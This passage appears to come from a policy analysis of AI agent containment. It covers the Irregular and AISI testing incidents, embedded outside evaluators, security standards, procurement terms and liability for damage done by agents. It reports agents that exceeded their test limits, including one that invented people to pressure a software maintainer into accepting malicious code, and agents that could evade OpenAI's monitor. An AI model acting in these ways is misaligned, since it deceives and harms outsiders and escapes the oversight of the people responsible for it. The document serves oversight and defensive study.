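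Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He said that several incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents, and that an outside reader could not test anything in Irregular's report. The report doesn't include a count of incidents, dates or criteria for judging whether the repairs worked.

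*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) treats the episode as a problem of managing a supplier, not of four laboratories losing control of their models. That is mostly right about the containment, but it understates the models' role, given what Anthropic found when it looked again.

Sharing a supplier helped once somebody had found the fault. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Irregular says it had told every affected laboratory by the end of the month. Rival laboratories don't normally read one another's test records, so Irregular was the only company that could connect the cases. If each laboratory had used a different evaluator with the same fault, each would have had to find it alone. But sharing also meant that one company's mistake exposed outsiders to models from four developers, much as a flaw in a popular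 commercial sandbox would.

The public found out much more slowly. On 7 August Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Later that month Irregular wrote that it had timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google's confirmation was still weeks away. Irregular may have felt that Google should announce this itself. A supplier with confidential clients will usually put their interests first, and the companies that the agents attacked weren't its clients. If the fictional company had shared a name with our online shop, the shop could have lost its customer database in a test of a product it didn't use, run by a company it had never heard of.

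### Internet access on purpose at AISI

AISI, which tests models for the British government, had a different kind of failure. In late July it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack, in 122 runs with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' classifiers against hacking, which it is allowed to do as a trusted tester.

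According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert.

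The agents also affected one another. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. An evaluator that tests several companies' models at once can therefore create interactions that none of those companies would see in its own tests.

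AISI says this was not an escape. Each agent ran in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out. The agents reached the internet through a connection AISI had given them. The mechanism worked, but the policy was too loose. AISI did set a narrower rule in the prompt, which listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. But the prompt didn't cover what they could do on the open internet, and no network control let them download tools while stopping them from deceiving strangers.

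This distinction helps in deciding what to repair. At AISI, neither a stronger virtual machine nor a different supplier's sandbox with the same permission would have made a difference. The maintainer had to deal with the agent whether or not anyone calls the incident an escape.

AISI's security team found the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

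The response was quick, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed for this test, and an agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone on for longer. AISI also admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a positive reason for granting internet access, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring that can block an action.

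AISI's own staff chose the policy, ran the sandbox and monitored the network, so they did not have to ask another company whether the connection should be open or for permission to stop the test. A separate security team within AISI caught what the testers had missed. This lends some support to NIST's view that colleagues can provide useful separation of duties, at least when the people who receive the alert can end the test.

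### Why the incidents don't give failure rates

Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006 (about one in 23,500) isn't directly comparable with AISI's ten in 122 (about one in 12). AISI counted any action outside the test's limits, including failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only cases where Claude got into a real system. Anthropic's total also isn't a count of Irregular's tests. AISI's tasks were hard, and faulty prompts in some runs made success within the rules look impossible to the agents.

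The number of unsanctioned actions also depends on which model is tested. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs at AISI included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. An evaluator that tested Mythos 5 more often would look worse than another evaluator with the same sandbox.

These cases are not enough to determine whether outside evaluators contain agents better or worse than laboratories do. A fair comparison would require the number of comparable tests each had run and an equally thorough search for failures, since an organisation that never searched would report none. Anthropic missed one incident in its first search and found it only while preparing files for METR.

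### The handover

The Irregular cases show how containment can fail when two competent companies share the work. Anthropic removed the model's safeguards, which was reasonable if the sandbox was sealed, and Irregular ran a realistic network, which was fine if everyone knew what it was connected to. Each company relied on a fact that the other was better placed to know, and apparently neither tested it.

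Our online shop could make the same mistake with an agent from one company and a sandbox from another. Its programmers might assume that the sandbox blocks unfamiliar sites by default, while the sandbox supplier assumes that each customer will specify which sites the agent may visit. Both products would work as documented, but the agent could still send the shop's customer list to an outside site.

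A written division of responsibilities helps. Irregular has promised a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, and OpenAI said it would review how it agrees scope, internet access and stopping conditions with outside testers. But a sandbox can be connected to the internet even when both companies have agreed in writing that it is offline, so somebody also has to test the connection.

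Under Anthropic's new rules for outside testers, published on 31 August, the sandbox may by default connect only to the service that runs the model, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, and monitor the run live so that they can end it if the agent leaves the agreed scope. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet instead of saying that it has no access, because the instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

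These are good rules, and Anthropic resumed outside testing under them. But they leave most of the checking to the evaluator, so Anthropic could again assume that someone else has checked. It has promised to check its suppliers more rigorously. Anthropic could do this most simply by repeating the connection test from inside the evaluator's sandbox before it hands over a model without safeguards.

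That would fit Anthropic's statement in July that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a better starting point than Meta's statement, which only named the contractor. Anthropic chose the evaluator, knew most about the model and decided to remove its safeguards, so it had plenty to fix without waiting for an agreement about blame. If Irregular took the same approach, both companies would check the connection, and a mistake by one of them need not harm anyone outside.

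Taken literally, the approach would divide the work poorly. Anthropic can't repair Irregular's network, and a check Anthropic adds for its own models doesn't protect Google's or Meta's. The supplier has to fix a shared fault, and its other customers need to know it has done so.

Anthropic hasn't been entirely consistent about this either. In its August post, it said that its internal security "was not a contributing factor" because the open connection was in a third party's environment. But it also admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, and that its security drive that spring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The admission is more useful, because deciding how closely to watch a contractor is part of a company's own security. The July promise covered only the repairs, and Anthropic did not accept sole responsibility for the damage.

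## Independent review, standards and purchasing rules

Anthropic trusted Irregular's network without testing the connection, although it could have. Customers have to trust developers in much the same way, but they can't test connections inside a developer's private systems. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside reviewers work in their offices. Buyers of other security products rely less on such invitations and more on published standards, accredited laboratories and contract terms. Parts of that system would suit agent sandboxes well.

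### Reviewers in the developers' offices

Until recently, outside testers often received only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Testers who receive only the model cannot examine those controls, which include the sandbox.

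In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The six-person team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues, and compares its members to the inspectors regulators place inside the largest banks. Anthropic also uses SecureBio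 and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and gave each of four organisations a separate subject. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are examining whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its own models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

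Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this arrangement looks like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers? | Anthropic chooses the organisation | OpenAI chooses the organisations, and also approves Transluce's individual staff |
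| Who pays? | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| What can they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | What each agreed scope allows; Transluce must ask for anything more, and OpenAI decides |
| Whom can they question? | Anthropic's staff | For Apollo, staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, or others once OpenAI is involved |
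| What can the company remove from a report? | Narrow categories, under the October terms | Confidential information; for Transluce, also every result on unreleased models |
| Can the company hold up a report? | It has no veto | It wants time to fix problems before publication |
| Can reviewers describe these limits? | Yes | Yes, at least Apollo and Transluce |

OpenAI's version falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,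 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The missing Slack access would matter a lot in a review of containment. Some of OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the emergency in July did not know about it. A reviewer is most likely to find such a gap by reading staff's messages to one another, because official documents contain only what the company already understands.

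None of the four projects is mainly about the strength of OpenAI's sandbox. METR's work on monitoring comes closest. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that METR's October 2026 review found ways for OpenAI's internal agents to evade their monitor. OpenAI then widened its monitoring, and the two organizations have agreed in outline to repeat the review. For now, customers will need another source to find out whether OpenAI's network filters work.

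### What the reviewers may publish

Anthropic said in October that it could require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR published its first large assessment under this relationship three weeks later. The assessment examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, so it provides no evidence about sandboxes, but it shows how redaction works in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, and METR held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main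 conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other AI developers move faster.

For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it announced in October. The work began in August, so older terms may explain the difference. This is still a large change from the spring, when METR reviewed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from a few cases it marks, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

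A report on containment would raise the same problem. The network plan, the list of services that agents can reach and the record of alerts that staff dismissed are not public, and Anthropic could fairly remove details that would help an attacker. But some findings would not help an attacker, such as a hypothetical result that agents reached the internet from two of 40 supposedly sealed environments. The contract should protect such findings from redaction.

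OpenAI's restrictions would limit reviewers more in the cases that matter most. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about unreleased models. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff ignored an alarm. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't establish it independently, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't tell readers about the alarm.

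According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants assessors to allow time for repairs before they publish. Security researchers do this routinely, and when the finding is a flaw in a sandbox, the delay protects everybody. It makes less sense for a finding about management, such as that staff let a dangerous test continue, because there is no flaw for attackers to exploit and the delay mostly benefits the company.

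Under one valuable term of its agreement, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes over access or redaction there. So at least one body that oversees OpenAI's executives will read the unredacted version, though the public has to trust the committee to act on it.

### Reviewers whom the company can send home

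*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and is too close to Anthropic, which can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

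Funding is less of a problem. METR runs on donations, accepts none from employees of the leading AI companies, and has taken no funding from the companies themselves. It does use a significant amount of free model access, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation. That access has some value, but losing it wouldn't force METR to close.

METR depends on the companies mainly for access. It has acknowledged that needing good relations with them affected some of its judgement calls, including which redactions it contested. The auditors in Gujarat had a similar worry about getting their next contract. Under the reform there, companies no longer paid or chose their auditors. The AI companies don't pay METR, but they still choose it.

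I think Gyges is right about authority but wrong to reject the whole arrangement, since METR's October review found real faults in a system that OpenAI controlled. Bank examiners also find faults, but they work for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss. An embedded reviewer at Anthropic can publish a complaint and hope that embarrassment pushes the company to act. Whether that works probably depends on how much attention the public pays.

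Deep access also makes the reviewer a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying and failing to get at internal data. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. If METR held detailed descriptions of several laboratories' sandboxes, a break-in there could be worse than one at any single laboratory. Reviewers therefore have good reason to work on the laboratory's own premises and machines, even though this lets the laboratory see what they are doing.

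### What NIST and OWASP ask for

Reviewers also need a standard to measure a sandbox against. NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, is the obvious candidate because federal agencies must already apply a baseline set of its controls, based on how much harm a failure could cause. The catalogue is voluntary for private companies unless a contract requires it.

Several of its controls fit agents closely even though NIST wrote them for ordinary software:

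| Control | What it requires | Where it is in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SC-39, process isolation | Each running process has its own separate area | All federal systems |
| SC-7(5), deny by default | The system blocks network traffic unless somebody has allowed it | Moderate- and high-impact systems |
| CA-2(1), independent assessors | People independent of the system assess its controls | Moderate- and high-impact systems |
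| AC-25, reference monitor | A tamper-proof checkpoint that is always invoked and small enough to test | None |

AC-25 is Anderson's 1972 definition almost unchanged, and no federal system has to meet it by default. An agency that chose it for an agent would have trouble finding a product that meets it, for the same reasons that applied to GCOS III. SC-7(5) is more practical. Codex's default, which cuts commands off from the network, would be a reasonable start towards meeting it, but an agent with an unfiltered connection would need a separate control between it and the network.

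None of these controls requires the isolation to come from a particular kind of company. The agency is responsible for having the controls in place, but it may build them, buy them or inherit them from a cloud provider. CA-2(1) requires only the assessor to be independent, and the assessor can be a colleague, much as AC-5 allows duties to be divided among colleagues.

NIST has been adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, which select and adjust controls for one kind of system. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed five, including overlays for single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers. A separate overlay for developers is sensible because a deployer can limit what an agent reaches on its own computers but has little control over how the developer trained or tested the agent. Overlays are guidance and become binding only when an agency or a contract adopts them.

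Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked the public in January 2026 how to secure AI agents, including how to limit and monitor the environments they work in. The next month it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols, along with research on agents' security and identity. This work is also voluntary, but it could lead to a common format for sandbox policies, which would let Docker's and OpenShell's customers change supplier without rewriting their rules.

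OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. It includes hijacking of an agent's goals, misuse of tools, abuse of the agent's identity and privileges, and unexpected code execution. For agents that run code, OWASP recommends sandboxing and limits on outgoing connections. The list is advice for people who build and defend these systems, so a developer can follow it with its own sandbox, and no one is required to check that sandbox.

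Some certification already exists, but it mostly covers how a company is run. An auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had this certificate, a year before the first of its models got out of a supposedly sealed test at Irregular. The auditor hadn't made a mistake, because the standard requires a company to have a process for handling AI risks but doesn't require anyone to test each sandbox by trying to open a public website from inside it.

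AIUC-1, a newer private scheme for agents, combines an audit with repeated technical testing. The start-up behind it also sells insurance for agents. An insurer that has to pay for failures has some reason to want strict tests, a better incentive than most auditors have. But a company that sells certificates also wants its customers to pass.

### How laboratories test cryptographic products

The US government has a more demanding system for cryptographic modules, the pieces of hardware or software that encrypt data and hold keys. A federal agency that uses cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information must use a module validated under a standard called FIPS 140. The process divides the work among separate organisations:

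1. The supplier builds the module and writes down exactly where its boundary is and what rules it enforces.
2. The supplier hires a private laboratory that NIST's accreditation programme has approved.
3. The laboratory runs published tests. For an encryption algorithm, it feeds in known inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. At the higher security levels, it also tests resistance to physical tampering.
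4. NIST and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate for the exact version and set-up that the laboratory tested.

A laboratory may not test a module that it helped to design or has a financial stake in. This rule has the same purpose as the limits on what auditors may sell. The supplier chooses and pays the laboratory, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. But it is harder for the laboratory to be lenient, because an encryption algorithm's output is either right or wrong, and a government reviewer reads every report before the supplier gets its certificate.

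The tests do catch mistakes. NIST reported early in the programme that laboratories had found security flaws in about half of 164 modules. The suppliers knew a laboratory would examine these modules, and presumably thought they were ready.

Testing laboratories also miss flaws. In 2017 researchers found that a library from the chip maker Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys for years, in products that had passed FIPS 140 testing and another major certification scheme. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The laboratories had tested what the standards required, which did not include checking for this weakness.

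### The same method for agent sandboxes

A laboratory could test much of a sandbox without using an AI model. It would write a program that behaves like the worst possible agent, run it inside the sandbox, and record what the program reached. The pass conditions could be as definite as those for encryption.

| What the laboratory tests | The product passes if | What would make the result out of date |
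|---|---|---|
| File limits | The program can't read a dummy key outside the permitted folders or change files there | A new sandbox version, default policy or operating-system kernel |
| Network limits | The program can't contact any address that isn't on the list | A new sandbox version or default list |
| Coverage | Every tool the agent can use passes through a limit | A new tool or a change to the harness |
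| Safe failure | The agent stops if the sandbox can't start or part of it is missing | A new harness or sandbox version |
| Protection of policy and logs | The program can't alter either | A new sandbox version |
| Classifier | It misses no more than a stated share of harmful actions | Any change to the classifier, and often to the agent's model |

Several products described earlier would fail at least one of these tests. Claude Code would fail the coverage test because of its built-in file tools. OpenShell's default setting and Cowork would fail the test for safe failure because both can keep running with part of their protection missing. Each maker documents this behavior and had a reason for it, but a published test result would make it easier for buyers to notice.

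The table also shows that most results still hold after a model update, so frequent updates are less of an obstacle than they first seem. Withholding a file, for example, works equally well against last year's model and this year's. A new model can invalidate the classifier's result, because a better model may phrase a harmful action more persuasively. OpenAI says that an agent's performance in tests depends on the harness and the environment as well as the model. So if a developer updates all three at once, a tester can't tell which results still hold.

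Frequent updates to the sandbox and harness are the bigger problem. If a supplier releases a new version every two weeks and a laboratory takes three months to test one, about six newer versions will exist by the time that version is certified. FIPS 140 validation has often taken longer than three months. The customer must then choose between the certified version and the one with the latest security fixes. For an agent sandbox, the newer version is nearly always the better choice, so a rule that made customers wait for slow certification could leave them less safe.

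If the product were split, a laboratory could examine the small, stable part, such as the microVM monitor, slowly and thoroughly. The supplier would run automatic tests on every release of the rest and publish the results, and customers could run the tests too. The split is easier if the supplier keeps shared mechanisms small, as Saltzer and Schroeder preferred, and writes as little new code as possible, as Anthropic advises. A developer that mixes the agent's limits into a large, fast-changing harness would have to retest nearly everything with each release.

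A laboratory can show that a sandbox stops known attacks, but not that it will stop new ones, and agents are getting better at finding new ones. OpenAI's agents discovered previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a mature commercial product, within weeks. A sandbox that deserved its certificate could become too weak within a year, even if its code hasn't changed. Certificates should therefore expire quickly and state how capable an attacker the laboratory used in its tests.

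Even a perfect test of the mechanism would have missed the summer's worst mistakes. Irregular's virtual machines may have been excellent, but they had an open connection, which a laboratory testing the product on its own premises would not have discovered. Somebody has to test the installed system, ideally every time it changes.

### What the US government requires when it buys AI

Government purchasing made FIPS 140 important. Suppliers pay for validation because they can't sell encryption products to federal agencies without it, and private customers then get the same modules. The main federal instructions on buying AI contain no such rule for agent isolation.

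The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued the central purchasing rule, memorandum M-25-22, in April 2025. It governs the terms on which civilian agencies buy AI systems. Agencies must protect themselves against dependence on one supplier, for instance by ensuring they can move their data elsewhere. They must stop suppliers from training public models on non-public government data without consent. They should also have suppliers notify them before adding new AI features to a product they have bought. A second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires contract terms on the accuracy and political neutrality of language models. Neither memorandum requires an agency to run an agent in a sandbox or to have anyone test one.

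Under FedRAMP, the US federal programme for cloud security, a company that sells cloud services to agencies must meet controls from NIST's catalogue, including those on isolation and network boundaries. An accredited assessor, hired by the company, must check those controls. These rules can cover an agent that runs in the supplier's cloud, but they don't cover one that runs commands on an employee's laptop.

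Congress also told the Defense Department, in the defence authorisation act for 2026, to develop security requirements for the AI it buys and put them into its contracts. The provision is mostly meant to protect AI systems from theft and tampering, and less to protect other systems from the AI.

The general purchasing rules let each agency decide how to handle gaps in a product's sandbox. For example, the sandbox in Anthropic's product for government agencies doesn't cover coding sessions on Windows. An agency could refuse to buy the product for that reason, or allow coding sessions only on other systems.

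### A purchaser's requirements

A customer can set its own terms without waiting for any of this. Suppose the online shop has grown to 40 programmers and wants to buy a coding agent. It could put five terms in its request to suppliers, each with a test that its own staff can run before signing.

| Term | What the shop asks for | How the shop checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable sandbox | The agent works inside a sandbox of the shop's choice, through a documented interface | Fix the same bug in two different sandboxes |
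| Policy locked by the customer | Only the shop's administrator can loosen the limits, and an update can't add permissions | Log in as an ordinary programmer and try to loosen them |
| Logs held by the customer | A record of every tool call and blocked connection goes to storage that neither the agent nor the developer can alter | Compare the record with the shop's own network log |
| Outside test results | A recent report that names the version, the tester, who paid and what the developer removed | Repeat three or four of the tests |
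| Notice of changed defaults | 30 days' warning before any default becomes looser | Compare the settings before and after each update |

The terms support one another. Suppose that a year later the developer adds several file-sharing sites to the agent's default list because customers have complained about blocked downloads. With notice alone, the shop would know about the change but might not be able to refuse it. With a locked policy alone, the shop's list would stay the same, but its programmers might ask for the new sites before the administrator knew what those sites do. With both, the administrator has a month to try the new list in a test project with a dummy customer file. The shop leaves off its list any new site to which the agent can upload that file. If the developer made the change without warning, the shop could find connections to unfamiliar addresses in its own logs.

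The notice period should apply only to changes that loosen settings. When Anthropic fixed the leak in Cowork, a 30-day wait would have left customers exposed for another month. A change that removes access should take effect at once, even if it breaks somebody's work, and the developer can explain afterwards. If an update loosens some settings and tightens others, the developer could release the tighter part first.

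Each of these terms has a drawback. A shop that supplies its own sandbox also takes responsibility for it, as customers of Anthropic's hosted agent service do. Full logs record in detail what each programmer did all day, so the shop needs a rule about who may read them. A locked policy depends on the person who sets it, and it gives little protection if a busy administrator approves every request from the programmers.

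Existing products meet some of the terms. OpenAI's agent-building kit accepts outside sandboxes, and administrators can lock the policy in Codex and in Docker's sandboxes. Cowork's cloud sessions would not meet the first term, because they run only in Anthropic's own sandbox.

The outside test report will be the hardest to get. Suppliers would probably offer their own documentation or a general security certificate instead, and the shop shouldn't accept either. It could settle for running the simple tests itself, which might take one engineer a few days.

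A company with 40 programmers will also rarely get an AI developer to change its standard contract, though it can use the list to choose between products or decide not to buy. A federal agency or a large bank has much more power to demand changes. Smaller customers would benefit too, since a developer that has built a replaceable sandbox for one large buyer has little reason to withhold it from the others.

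All five terms protect the purchaser. The owners of other systems that the shop's agent might reach get no logs, no notice and no say in the policy, and a purchaser has little commercial reason to add a term for them. The government is better placed to do so, because it buys agents and also answers to the people whose systems those agents might damage. It could require that an agent bought with public money connect only to systems whose owners have agreed or that offer a public service for the purpose. That would be stricter than any default described so far, and some agencies would complain about the inconvenience.

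## Liability when containment fails

When an AI agent damages someone else's system, the system's owner usually has no contract with the agent's developer, the sandbox supplier or the deployer. The owner can sue any of them, but those three have often already agreed how to divide the cost, in contracts the owner has never seen.

Suppose the online shop runs one company's coding agent in another company's sandbox. While fixing a delivery bug, the agent deletes the booking records of the courier company that carries the shop's parcels. Each of the three companies contributed to the accident:

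- The developer's agent cleared out records that nobody had asked it to touch.
- The supplier's network filter had a flaw, and let the agent reach an address that wasn't on the approved list.
- The shop had left the courier's administrator key in the project folder, where the agent could read it.

All the figures in this example are invented. The courier loses $1 million, made up of $300,000 spent rebuilding its records and $700,000 in lost business. Suppose a court would put 30% of the blame on the developer, 30% on the sandbox supplier and 40% on the shop. The shop pays $60,000 a year for the agent and $12,000 for the sandbox.

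### The contracts

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence. They also exclude lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses. Anthropic promises to defend business customers against claims that its service infringes intellectual property, and the cap doesn't apply to that promise. Anthropic makes no similar promise about damage an agent does.

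The customer must in turn defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to data the customer provided. A developer with the same terms could argue that the key in the project folder was such data, and that the shop should therefore cover the courier's whole claim against the developer.

OpenAI's business agreement of January 2026 has the same 12-month cap, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* in ConductAtlas' archive of company terms. The cap doesn't protect a company that was grossly negligent or deliberately caused the harm, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026). Anthropic's terms state no such exception, but for American customers they are governed by California law, which doesn't let a company limit its liability for deliberate harm.

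OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also make customers responsible for what its agentic features do on their behalf, for setting "appropriate limits" and for reviewing the agent's actions. So even a customer that never changed OpenAI's defaults is legally responsible for those limits.

Docker's (2026) agreement, updated in August, is the most explicit about agents. The customer decides which folders and network addresses to permit, and looks after its own keys. Between the two companies, the customer is solely responsible for an agent's actions "as if Customer had performed them directly", whether or not they were foreseeable. Docker limits its liability to 12 months' fees for the relevant service, and the losses it excludes include "failure of security mechanisms", which a sandbox customer would be most likely to complain about.

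If an outsider sues Docker over what a customer's agent did inside a sandbox, the customer must also pay Docker's legal costs and any damages. The clause has no stated exception for faults in the sandbox. California courts usually look for clear wording before making one company pay for another's active negligence, so Docker might not be able to enforce the clause in full.

E2B, a smaller sandbox supplier, had a similar clause with a narrow exception. Its *Terms of Service* (2024) did not require customers to cover claims that resulted exclusively from E2B's own negligence. The exception wouldn't help the shop, which was also at fault. The terms also prohibited customers from testing the service for vulnerabilities. Read literally, this could stop a careful purchaser from checking whether the network filter works.

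These are standard terms, and the shop is probably too small to negotiate better ones.

### What the caps leave with the shop

The shop's final bill depends on whom the courier sues and which clauses the suppliers can enforce.

| What happens | Developer pays | Sandbox supplier pays | Shop pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays its share of the blame | $300,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| The courier collects everything from the shop, which recovers the full amount of both caps | $60,000 | $12,000 | $928,000 |
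| The same, but the suppliers show that the shop's loss is indirect | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| The courier collects each company's share, and the sandbox supplier makes the shop cover its part | $300,000 | $0 | $700,000 |

In the second case, the shop bears nearly 93% of the loss, although it was 40% to blame. It would bear even more if either supplier paid less than its cap, and a supplier with Docker's terms would argue that it owes nothing for an agent's autonomous actions.

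The courier never agreed to these caps, so it can sue the developer or the sandbox supplier for far more than a year's fees. A supplier can pass the cost to the shop only if the shop has the money. If the shop goes bankrupt with $200,000 left, the supplier's right to reimbursement is worth little. Suppliers therefore do have a reason to protect outsiders, but that reason is strongest when their customers have little money.

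In the second case, the developer bears 6% of the loss and the sandbox supplier 1.2%. Both shares are far below the one-third at which the developer in the earlier incentive model chose a safer default. Reputational harm would add to both figures.

The caps protect a supplier less when one flaw affects many customers. Suppose a supplier has 5,000 customers paying $12,000 a year, and its liability to each is capped at a year's fees. If its filter fails for all of them, it could owe up to $60 million, a full year's revenue.

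### Proving negligence

To win a negligence case in the United States, the courier has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. A well-known test comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a company should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose it would have cost the shop $2,000 a year to keep the courier's key away from the agent, and this would have removed a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. The expected loss was $10,000, so the shop should have spent the $2,000. *L* is the whole loss, including the part that falls on strangers. A court that applies the test is asking the company to act as if it bore all the harm itself.

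Common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios. A developer that leaves its sandbox off by default might also be negligent, even if its competitors do the same.

The courier also has to show that its loss is of a kind courts will compensate. American courts are often reluctant to compensate a stranger for purely financial loss caused by negligence. In 2019 California's supreme court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage. If a court treats the courier's deleted records as damaged property, the courier may recover the cost of rebuilding them and the income it lost because of the deletion. If not,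 its negligence claim could fail entirely.

If the claim succeeds, California law lets the courier collect all of its financial loss from any one company whose negligence contributed to it. That company can then seek contributions from the others, subject to their contracts. The award would be smaller if the courier was partly at fault, for example because it kept no backup.

American law on defective products can make a manufacturer pay without proof of negligence, but courts developed it for physical goods and disagree about when it covers software. It also generally excludes purely financial loss, so it might not help the courier much.

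### When the agent acted on its own

A California statute known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So neither the developer nor the shop could answer the courier's claim by arguing that the agent deleted the records on its own.

AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. The courier still has to prove negligence or another legal claim, and the companies can still argue that they did not cause the loss, could not have foreseen it, or were less at fault than somebody else. The foreseeability argument weakened in 2026 because, after the Hugging Face breach, a developer can hardly claim that nobody expected agents to enter strangers' systems.

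The sandbox supplier may fall outside the statute if it neither made nor used the AI. The defence the statute forbids would be of little use to the supplier anyway, because its own fault was in an ordinary network filter.

### Defective products in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

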